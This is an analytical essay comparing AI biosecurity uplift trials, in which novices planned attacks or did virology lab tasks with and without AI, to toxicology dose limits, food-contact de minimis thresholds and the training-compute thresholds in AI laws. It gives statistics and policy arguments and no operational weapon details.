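In 2025 Anthropic ran several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one of these trials had only eight to ten people per group, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

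Two trials from early 2026 show that the effect of AI access depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On one coding task the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, but on a set of long virology questions the people without AI did slightly better.

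The other trial took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques. All could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

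Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the experimenters tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

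Before this trial, the only public studies of hands-on laboratory work were tiny or very short. One was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which compared access to a reasoning model with access to the internet alone.

A team at Amazon then ran a much larger planning trial on a model the company had not yet released. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked more than 500 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In biology, 49 people used the model from the start, 45 planned without it, and another 45 planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

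Unlike the companies' policies, this trial set a numerical threshold. Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand that uplift would count as "material" only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. The biology plans showed no material uplift, but the radiological ones did. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when tested again.

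### Turning a dose limit into an uplift limit

An uplift trial already has most of the parts of a benchmark-dose study.

| Benchmark dose | Uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Animals or people without the chemical | People without AI |
| A small, fixed increase in harm | A fixed rise in task success |
| Lower bound on the dose that causes it | Upper bound on the rise the model causes |

The last row is reversed because toxicologists and AI developers estimate different things. A toxicologist fixes the harm and looks for the dose that causes it, so caution means assuming that a lower dose might be enough. An AI developer wants to know how much a particular model helps, so caution means assuming that it might help more than the trial's average suggests. Raman and colleagues suggest, as one option, that developers compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit and run a larger trial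 if the interval overlaps the limit.

Amazon's rule, by contrast, counts uplift only if the result is statistically significant, so it repeats the main flaw of the older toxicology method, in which a small study makes a substance look safe. Gupta and colleagues also tightened their significance test because they were making many comparisons at once. Scientists do this to avoid announcing effects that aren't real, but in a safety test it makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. A real attacker also doesn't need a model that is good at both writing plans and revising them, since either would be enough. The best part of Amazon's rule is the 10% figure, because the team committed to it before seeing any results.

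### What counts as too much help

The most specific proposals for a limit come from Raman and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it did one of the following:

- raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raised the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
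- took a non-expert halfway to the level of a human expert, provided that this was a rise of at least 10 points.

The words "at any relevant stage" make these limits stricter than they look. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the students' average gain was tiny, but on two of the five tasks GPT-4 raised them to the level of experts working without it. If either gain was as large as 10% of the scale, GPT-4 exceeded the halfway limit.

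The 25 points come from Anthropic, which had used a rise of that size in accuracy as a "yellow line", a warning level below its "red line" of full human expertise. Raman and colleagues adopted the yellow line to leave a margin of safety. It stays fixed whatever current models can do, but they didn't derive it from the number of deaths it would allow. The same goes for Amazon's 10%. Toxicologists don't derive their usual 10% from an acceptable number of deaths either, but they then set the actual limit far below the dose that produces that 10%, a step that a 25-point limit on uplift lacks.

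### One trial, three sample sizes

The cell-growing task shows how the method would work in practice. Access to AI raised the success rate by 13.5 points, from 55.3% to 68.8%. The uncertainty in a difference between two groups is roughly

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in each group. With groups of 77 and 76, the standard error is about 7.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from about −2 to 29 points. The upper end is above 25, so by the Berkeley limit the trial has not shown that mid-2025 models were safe on this task.

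Now keep the success rates the same and change only the number of people.

| Participants | 95% interval (points) | Is the rise significant? | Is the upper end below 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −29 to 56 | No | No |
| 153 (the actual trial) | −2 to 29 | No | No |
| 612 | 6 to 21 | Yes | Yes |

The two tests lead to opposite decisions in every row. A developer who looks for a significant rise will pass the model after the small trials, when the true effect could be very large, and flag it after the large trial, even though that trial shows the effect is below the limit. A developer who looks at the upper end will do the reverse, and also has a reason to pay for more participants. In this case, about 270 would have been enough.

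Anthropic's 2025 trial had about twenty participants. Gupta and colleagues describe an early trial by the research organisation RAND that compared only 15 teams and found no significant difference between those with and without AI. OpenAI's 2024 trial had about 25 people in each group. If a symmetric interval around the experts' gain of 0.88 includes zero, it also includes 1.76, nearly a fifth of the scale. OpenAI warned that its trial could detect only very large effects and that statistical significance alone was a poor guide to danger.

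The upper end of the interval is also less sensitive to arbitrary choices. When Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the 128 people who had attended almost every session, the rise in cell-growing success became statistically significant, so anyone relying on the significance test would have reversed their verdict. The upper end moved only from 29 points to about 33.

If the limit were Amazon's 10 points and a model's true effect were a 13.5-point rise, adding participants to the trial would only confirm that the model exceeds the limit. Toxicologists would calculate a larger effect, because they measure it only among subjects who would otherwise have been unaffected. About 45% of people failed to grow the cells without AI, so a 13.5-point rise is 30% of that group, three times the usual benchmark response.

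The full laboratory sequence shows a weakness of limits set in percentage points. So few people completed it that the upper end of the interval is only about 6 points, below both 10 and 25. Yet the same data are also consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.6. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3% would add only two points but triple the expected number of successful attacks. A limit in percentage points suits the individual steps, at which many people succeed. For the whole attack, a regulator should also limit the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it.

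### What is the dose?

The translation so far has not used the word "dose". A toxicologist can weigh a dose, but it is much harder to say what an AI user gets more or less of.

One candidate for the dose is the model itself, with each generation counting as a larger dose than the last. But nobody can say that one model is 1.4 times another, the way 14 milligrams is 1.4 times 10. Training compute would supply a unit, but it is only loosely related to a model's capability. A test score would supply another, but that raises the problems of choosing a test.

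Access is easier to define, because a person either has the model or doesn't. The trials compare these two groups, which is enough to measure a difference but not to fit a dose-response curve, since countless curves pass through two points.

That leaves the amount of use, which Hong and colleagues logged. It ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Heavier users were not clearly more likely to grow their cells successfully, which the researchers take as evidence against "a simple dose-response relationship". This evidence is fairly weak because the participants chose their own dose, and people who are struggling tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. The interval for the effect also runs from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage. A better experiment would randomly assign people different amounts of AI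 use.

Even then, the substance, in this case the AI models, might change during the experiment. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

There is also little reason to expect the chance of a successful attack to rise steadily as AI assistance improves. Making a weapon takes many steps, and failure at any one of them can ruin the attempt. Suppose there are ten steps and the chance of success at each is independent of the others. If one AI model raises that chance from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 3% to 11%. If the next model raises it to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 35%. Both models improve each step by ten percentage points, but the second adds about three times as much to the overall chance of success.

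The laboratory trial may have caught the early part of such a curve, since the AI group was ahead at nearly every step but no more successful at the end. Progress through the steps is therefore a better early warning than final success, and a trial that records only final success could give almost no warning of approaching danger.

### From a task to an attack

No ethical trial can measure the harm itself, so experimenters have to use a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in can determine the result. AI helped novices a lot with computer-based problems and much less with laboratory work. In the Amazon trial, specialists rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology cases, yet the people it taught did not write materially better plans. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the scores for "likelihood of success" are specialists' guesses.

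European food regulators also used a stand-in when they based their PFAS limit on antibodies rather than disease. But doctors have good reason to think that a child with fewer antibodies is more likely to fall ill. Nobody has comparable evidence linking a better score on a written plan to a successful attack. A regulator can get stronger evidence by testing each stage of an attack separately, in a laboratory where possible, but some stages will remain impossible to test. Hong and colleagues, for example, left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

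Attackers also differ from the volunteers in the laboratory trial, who had four hours of training in how to use AI and weren't allowed to study at home. Someone who wants to build a weapon can practise for months, learn to ask better questions, switch models and try to get round the safeguards, whereas a rat can't decide to become more sensitive to a chemical. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

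Experimenters can deal with some of this. Most of these trials removed at least some of the models' safeguards. Raman and colleagues also want testers to give models extra tools and further training where an attacker could foreseeably do the same. Regulators could borrow an idea from toxicologists, who pay special attention to the most sensitive people. For AI, these are probably people with some relevant skill, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Both of the large 2026 trials in which people wrote attack plans or did laboratory work recruited participants with little training. We can't learn much from these trials about capable graduate students, for whom the uplift could be much larger.

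### Keeping a group without AI

For now, experimenters can find people to work without AI, but it takes effort. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and on the laboratory's network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group still said they had occasionally used AI to help them study. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

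This will get harder because future volunteers may have learned their biology from an AI tutor, and blocking a website won't remove what they know. The internet is also filling with AI-written text. OpenAI's baseline of "tools available in 2021" has the advantage of being fixed, but to apply it literally, a tester would need a working copy of the 2021 web and a search engine for it. PFAS researchers faced the same problem once the chemicals had reached everyone's blood, and they solved it by using old frozen samples.

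The equivalent for AI would be to run large control groups now, on tasks that cover every stage a regulator cares about, and to preserve everything needed to repeat the comparison: the questions, the grading rules, the participants' answers and an archive of the sources they could use. Graders could later score old and new answers together, without knowing which were which. The main weakness is that people recruited in 2030 will differ from those recruited in 2026 in ways unrelated to the model under test.

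A preserved model would help with that. Suppose a trial today finds that model A adds 10 points compared with no AI, give or take 8. Five years later, when nobody can recruit a clean control group, a second trial compares model B with the preserved model A and finds a further 8 points, again give or take 8. If the two effects add up, model B adds 18 points compared with no AI. The margins of error combine to about 11 points, so the upper end is 29. Each trial by itself would have met a 25-point limit, with upper ends of 18 and 16, but together they show that model B might exceed it. A series of comparisons like this can still estimate a new model's effect compared with no AI, but the uncertainty grows with each comparison.

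### Models nobody has built

A preserved control group lets a regulator judge each new model by the same standard, but not in advance. Toxicologists mostly extrapolate from a harmful dose to a much lower limit, whereas AI developers have to extrapolate from the models they have tested to stronger, untested ones. No amount of data from the weaker models shows where the dose-response curve turns steep.

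Expert judgement is a poor substitute so far. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help, even though the models already existed. Their errors were on the cautious side, but future errors may not be.

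Trials are slow as well. Hong and colleagues ran their last laboratory session on 22 August 2025 and published their results on 18 February 2026. By then, people had been using the tested models for at least six months. A regulator who wants to act before release needs quicker tests that give warning at a lower level of capability, with full trials to check whether those tests predict anything.

Google already uses "alert thresholds" of this sort, meant to flag that a model may reach the danger level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from dangerous, the company may update the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the alert came too early and the danger level stays fixed. But Gupta and colleagues write that the scoring rules, scenarios and "threshold values" will probably all need to change as models improve. New scenarios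 may well be necessary, but if the permitted rise of 10% is increased because better models keep exceeding it, the trial will have no fixed limit, even with a control group and a large sample.

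## De minimis limits: how food regulators treat chemicals nobody has tested

Nobody has tested most of the chemicals that get into food in tiny amounts, such as those shed by bottles, wrappers and cereal boxes. Regulators can't demand a two-year animal study of each one, so they set a very low level below which they leave a chemical alone, even if they don't know what it does. Lawyers call this a *de minimis* limit, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Unlike a benchmark dose, regulators can set this limit before anyone has studied the substance. AI regulators also need limits they can set before anyone has studied the capability.

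### A ban with no lower limit

US law started from the opposite idea, that no amount of a carcinogen was too small to matter. In the 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed food to contain small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. Congressman James Delaney wanted to ban this outright, and in 1958 Congress added his clause to the food law. The Delaney Clause forbids regulators to treat any dose of an additive as safe if the additive causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists had told Congress that they couldn't identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colour additives in 1960.

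Better chemical analysis soon made a limit of zero hard to apply. Any two materials in contact exchange some molecules, so a bottle always sheds something into a drink. For three decades FDA staff had written letters telling packaging companies that they needed no approval, sometimes because tests had found "no detectable migration" into food. In a 1993 proposed rule, *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles*, the agency admitted that newer instruments could find much smaller quantities and that some of the letters might no longer be valid. A limit set at whatever instruments can detect gets stricter as instruments improve, even when the packaging stays the same.

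A ban on AI models that give any measurable help with weapons would have the same defect. Larger uplift trials can detect smaller effects, so more models would fail as evaluators recruited more participants, even if the models were no more dangerous.

### The courts refuse an exception

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA argued that it could ignore any risk below one in a million.

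The advocacy group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but concluded, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. For comparison, the court cited an estimate that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk if the peanuts contain the permitted level of aflatoxins, a group of mould toxins.

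The judges also saw that the clause could make people less safe. It covers only cancer, so a manufacturer who can't use a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect. But Congress had plausible reasons for a rigid rule. Its members feared cancer, thought the public could do without some lipstick colors, and expected regulators to return to Congress if the science changed.

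The EPA lost a similar case five years later. It had found that four pesticides caused cancer but still allowed them in processed foods such as raisins and flour because it considered the risk negligible. According to a 1994 report by the GAO, the US government's audit office, the EPA generally used "negligible" to mean an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less.

The law was odd. It let farmers use carcinogenic pesticides on raw crops, and it let the residue remain in processed food as long as processing didn't concentrate it. The EPA cited a study suggesting that strict enforcement could bar some pesticides while permitting others that carried a greater cancer risk. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument, writing that "[i]f there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

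In August 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause (Cross 1997, *The Consequences of Consensus*). The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats. The revocation takes full effect in January 2027. Public Citizen had challenged the dye in the 1980s.

Both courts ruled that an agency can't add an exception that the legislature left out, though neither rejected the agencies' estimates of the risk. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to ignore very small risks should therefore put that in the statute.

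### Where one in a million comes from

Nobody derived the one-in-a-million figure from evidence about what people will accept. Mantel and Bryan (1961), two scientists at the US National Cancer Institute, needed a definition of "virtual safety" for a statistical method and chose a risk of 1 in 100 million. Asked about that figure, Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat," according to Kelly (1991) in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*. Kelly also found no official at the agencies she contacted who knew the basis for one in a million.

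In 1973, the FDA proposed a lifetime cancer risk limit of 1 in 100 million in a rule on carcinogenic drugs for livestock. Its final rule, issued in 1977, raised the limit a hundredfold to 1 in a million, which the agency described as "essentially zero". If all 340 million Americans ran that risk, about 340 would get cancer from it over their lifetimes, or four or five a year. Under the original limit, the lifetime total would be three or four.

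Other programmes tolerate more risk. According to the US National Academies, the EPA decided that a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 from air pollution might be acceptable for the most exposed person, while it tried to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

The figure is arbitrary, but it is still a useful reference point because it refers to a number of cancers, which doesn't change when companies invent new chemicals. Anyone who thinks 340 cases is too many can say so. An AI threshold that depends on whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker is much harder to dispute, because nobody has said how many attacks that allows.

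### Half a part per billion

In 1995 the FDA used the one-in-a-million figure to set a limit for packaging chemicals that nobody had tested. Its final rule allows a substance to avoid the full approval process if it makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. For someone who consumes 3 kg of food and drink a day, that is 1.5 micrograms.

The agency started with a database of more than 3,500 long-term animal studies of 975 chemicals and selected the 477 chemicals that had clearly caused cancer when animals ate them. For each one, it looked at the dose that gives cancer to half the animals, after allowing for tumours that would have appeared anyway. To be cautious, analysts usually assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. If so, a dose 500,000 times smaller would give cancer to one in a million.

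The potencies of the 477 chemicals formed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Most would pose a cancer risk below one in a million if they made up 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet for a lifetime. The FDA inferred that the same would probably be true of an untested chemical, even if it later turned out to cause cancer. Other kinds of harm generally require higher doses. Of 220 chemicals in two-year feeding studies, only five had toxic effects below 1,000 parts per billion, and none did below 100.

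Some carcinogens may be potent enough to exceed the one-in-a-million risk at the limit, but an untested chemical may not cause cancer at all. Suppose one untested chemical in ten is a carcinogen, and a third of carcinogens are that potent. Then only about one exempt chemical in thirty would exceed the risk. These numbers are invented, but the argument has this form. It depends on two assumptions that the FDA stated openly: the 477 chemicals are representative of all carcinogens, known and unknown, and an untested chemical is very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and far more potent than usual.

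The FDA could have chosen a very different limit. Food Safety Magazine's *How FDA's Threshold of Regulation Program Works* mentions a 1987 analysis by outside scientists that suggested a practical limit between 1 part per trillion and 5 parts per billion, a 5,000-fold range. The FDA chose 0.5 parts per billion partly for convenience. If a type of packaging touches 5% of a person's food, 0.5 parts per billion of the whole diet corresponds to 10 parts per billion in the food it touches, a level most laboratories could measure.

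The agency kept the exemption narrow. It refused to cover substances that companies add to food on purpose. It refused to let companies decide for themselves whether they qualified, because experts could disagree about the assumptions behind an exposure estimate. It also would not exempt a whole family of chemicals based on tests of one or two members. Dioxins, for example, include 75 related molecules whose toxicity varies widely with the number and position of their chlorine atoms.

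Because of the Delaney Clause, the exemption doesn't cover known carcinogens. A company may therefore use an untested chemical at a concentration at which it could not use a known weak carcinogen, so it has little reason to test the chemical.

### The threshold of toxicological concern

The FDA sets its limit low because it treats every untested chemical as a possible carcinogen. Toxicologists can often estimate the danger more precisely from the molecule's structure. *Correlation of Structural Class with No-Observed-Effect Levels* (Munro, Ford and colleagues, 1996) collected animal studies of 613 chemicals, including drugs, pesticides, food ingredients and industrial chemicals. It sorted them using 33 questions, mostly about structure, that Ford and two other scientists had published in 1978.

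Class I contains simple molecules that the body handles easily, such as the sweetener mannitol. Class III contains molecules whose structure gives no reason to presume safety, such as chlorobenzene, and Class II contains those in between. The classes differed in toxicity, with a median no-effect level of 116 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day in Class I, 26 in Class II and 9 in Class III.

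For Class III, the calculation went as follows:

1. For each of the 448 chemicals, take the lowest no-effect level from any study, whatever the species, sex or type of harm. If it comes from a study of only a few months, divide it by three to estimate the result of a longer one.
2. Fit a curve to the 448 results and find the 5th percentile, the level that 95% of the chemicals exceed. This is 0.15 mg/kg/day.
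3. Multiply by 60 for a person who weighs 60 kg, which gives 9 mg a day.
4. Divide by the usual safety factor of 100, which gives 0.09 mg, or 90 micrograms a day.

Toxicologists call the result a threshold of toxicological concern. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019), EFSA's manual for this method, uses the three class limits and adds two stricter ones.

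| Type of chemical | 5th percentile (mg/kg/day) | Limit (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| Class II | 0.91 | 540 |
| Class III | 0.15 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates (two groups that include many insecticides) | 0.03 | 18 |
| Chemicals that may damage DNA | Set from cancer data | 0.15 |

Suppose a laboratory finds an unknown by-product in a soft drink, and people who drink a lot of it would swallow 20 micrograms of the by-product a day. If its structure suggests that it could damage DNA, that exposure is more than a hundred times the limit for such chemicals, and the regulator needs a proper assessment. If it doesn't, and the molecule falls into Class III, the exposure is under a quarter of that class's limit, and the regulator can turn to something more urgent. A chemical that exceeds its limit may still be safe, but the regulator can't use the shortcut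 to decide that.

The Class II limit has weaker support than the others because it rests on only 28 chemicals, so its 5th percentile depends heavily on the fitted curve. Munro and colleagues got 0.91 from the curve but 1.6 when they estimated the percentile without assuming a particular shape. EFSA's scientists recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II chemicals as Class III, but later returned to the separate limit. However, several groups have repeated the analysis with other data and reached broadly similar limits for the classes.

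### Exclusions, structural alerts and read-across

Some chemicals are so potent that the general limits wouldn't protect people from them. More and colleagues therefore exclude several groups of strong carcinogens, including aflatoxin-like substances, as well as steroids and chemicals that build up in the body, such as dioxins. They also exclude metals, proteins and nanomaterials, because the databases contain few or no comparable substances. Hydrazines are no longer excluded, because only 2 of the 57 tested would pose a cancer risk above one in a million at the strictest limit.

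To decide which limit applies, assessors look for structural alerts, parts of a molecule that often react with DNA or cause some other harm. Because software can miss them, EFSA recommends at least two independent prediction models. Alerts also produce false alarms. One system flags every molecule with an aldehyde group, although the body quickly makes aldehydes harmless.

Read-across predicts the toxicity of an untested chemical from tests on a few similar ones. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (Hartung and Rovida, 2025) reports that EFSA's panels have used the method for decades for flavourings but hardly ever for the active ingredients of pesticides. EFSA published its first general guidance on read-across, *Guidance on the use of read‐across for chemical safety assessment* (Hougaard Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. It asks assessors to define the question,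 describe the untested chemical, find and evaluate similar ones, predict the missing data, estimate the uncertainty and report the result. A computed similarity score isn't enough, because molecules with similar structures can behave differently in the body. Assessors should also consider how the body absorbs and breaks down each chemical and how the chemical could cause harm.

Hougaard Bennekou and colleagues also require a strong comparison to conclude that a chemical is harmless, though a fairly weak one may be enough to conclude that it is hazardous. AI regulators could adopt the same rule. If a tested model can guide a novice through growing a virus, a regulator can reasonably presume that a slightly modified version can too. But if a developer claims that a modified version is safe because the original was, the developer should have to show that the changes didn't add the dangerous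 ability or remove the safeguards.

### Small exposures and rare poisons

One objection to de minimis limits is that people encounter many chemicals at once. A thousand substances that each carry a one-in-a-million risk add up to a risk of about one in a thousand. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a person would need exposure to more than 2,000 such chemicals to reach a hundredth of an average male smoker's risk. That is a fair reply for cancer, since most exempt chemicals would fall well below one in a million.

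The argument is less convincing for chemicals that cause the same kind of harm. Three Class III substances at 40 micrograms each would all fall below the 90-microgram limit, although together they come to 120. For a known mixture, More and colleagues recommend that assessors start by assuming that the doses add up. This helps when the substances arrive in one product and one assessor sees them all, but much less when they come from different products, as would usually be the case with AI models from competing companies.

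The other main objection concerns rare, very potent chemicals. By design, about one chemical in twenty has a no-effect level below the 5th percentile. In Class III, 24 of the 448 chemicals did, all of them drugs, pesticides or industrial chemicals. The safety factor of 100 mostly solves this problem, since even the most potent of the 24 had a no-effect level about three times the limit for people. That margin is much smaller than the intended factor of 100, but it means that none of the 448 chemicals had shown harm in animals at a dose as low as the limit.

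That reassurance covers only the kinds of harm that experimenters had looked for. EFSA based its limits for PFAS and bisphenol A on subtle changes in the immune system. The limits work out at 0.63 and 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, both below even the 2.5 nanograms allowed for chemicals that may damage DNA. An assessor who knew how slowly the body clears PFAS would have excluded them from the method, but assessors can exclude chemicals only for dangers already discovered. Many scientists dispute the bisphenol A limit, but even the German risk institute's much looser figure of 200 nanograms is less than a seventh of what the method allows for Class III.

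### Does the newcomer belong to the group?

Regulators base all these limits on chemicals that toxicologists have already tested, which is reasonable only if the untested chemical comes from the same population. If an untested Class III chemical is effectively a random draw from the population that produced the 448 tested ones, the chance that it is more toxic than all of them is 1 in 449. There is some reason to expect it to be less toxic than the tested chemicals, because toxicologists often chose chemicals for extensive testing when their structure looked suspicious. The database therefore probably contains a larger share of highly toxic chemicals than the population as a whole.

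Developers spend a great deal of money to make each new frontier model more capable than earlier ones, so a new model will often be the most capable yet, not a random draw. The tested models are older and mostly weaker, so they are a poor guide to the danger of the next one, and adding more of them to the database wouldn't help.

European law requires toxicity data for pesticides and food additives, and assessors may not substitute a threshold of toxicological concern. *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* (Serafimova, Coja and Kass, 2021) describes the threshold's use for substances such as contaminants and minor breakdown products, for which the law doesn't specify any tests. Frontier models are more like pesticides, because companies design both to be powerful, so they also need tests of their own.

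The method also relies on low exposure. A smaller dose of a chemical generally does less harm, but a capable terrorist can still cause a catastrophe with an AI model that has few other users. A regulator therefore can't exempt a model just because few people use it.

De minimis limits are better suited to the many small or specialised models that no regulator has time to examine. A regulator could test a few hundred of them and exempt new ones of the same kind, much as some laws use training compute as a screening level. From the start, it would need a list of models that do not qualify for the exemption, such as any trained on data about dangerous pathogens. It would also have to repeat the tests regularly, because developers keep finding ways to make small models more capable.

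Those repeat tests could make the calibration circular again if the regulator chose the wrong percentile. When toxicologists add more potent poisons to their database, the 5th percentile falls and the limit gets stricter. If an AI regulator exempted every model that scored below the 95th percentile of current models on a test of dangerous abilities, stronger models would raise the percentile and loosen the limit. To make the limit stricter instead, the regulator has to fix the amount of harmful help it will tolerate, then find the model size below which nearly all tested models give no more than that. As small models become more dangerous, that size shrinks and fewer models qualify for the exemption.

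## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers have set training-compute thresholds for AI models. The law presumes that a model below the threshold needs no special scrutiny, even if nobody has tested it. Developers take on extra duties for models above the threshold. Food regulators similarly exempt an untested chemical when people swallow very little of it.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it |
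|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Tell the government about training runs and share safety test results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, plus $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to California's |

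The US order also covered large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the cut-off as 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster can perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

The EU also has a lower threshold. Under European Commission guidelines, a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training used at least 10^23 operations, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). Its developer then has some basic duties. At 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

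California's threshold includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law's revenue condition limits most of its duties to the largest companies. Their published frameworks must cover how they assess a model before deployment, protect unreleased weights and respond to safety incidents, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Illinois has since enacted a law that imposes the same kinds of duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

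These laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers have to look for danger and disclose what they find. None of them forbids a training run for being too large.

### Counting the operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each token of training text, the computer uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. This gives a simple formula:

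training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same total. That total is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's.

Some models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold.

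A company chooses both inputs before it starts training, so it can calculate the total compute in advance. When a company publishes neither number, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly putting the model above the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no regulatory regime with an independent technical way to check the totals that companies report.

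### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The European Commission's original proposal regulated AI by its use, such as screening job applicants. According to the think tank CERRE (2025), ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still working on the text, and they responded with a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, which they identified by training compute.

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and that training Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, took 5.0 × 10^25. The EU threshold was therefore about half of GPT-4's total and a fifth of Gemini Ultra's, and it applied to almost no models except the few largest of the day.

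The Act's wording suggests that this was the intention. It defines "high-impact capabilities", which 10^25 operations are supposed to indicate, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading general-purpose models. The definition doesn't mention an amount of harm, so it could cover leading models that are harmless and miss a dangerous model that is slightly less capable.

The US order came out in October 2023 with a threshold nearly five times the compute used to train GPT-4. No publicly known model exceeded it until xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The American threshold gave more warning than the European one, since it applied to models that companies had yet to build. But nobody knew how far either threshold was from the amount of compute that would make a model dangerous. Both thresholds are also round powers of ten, which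 suggests that they weren't calculated precisely.

California's revenue condition came out of political bargaining. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million while narrowing the bill to answer objections. SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before, used a training cost of $100 million instead of a revenue condition.

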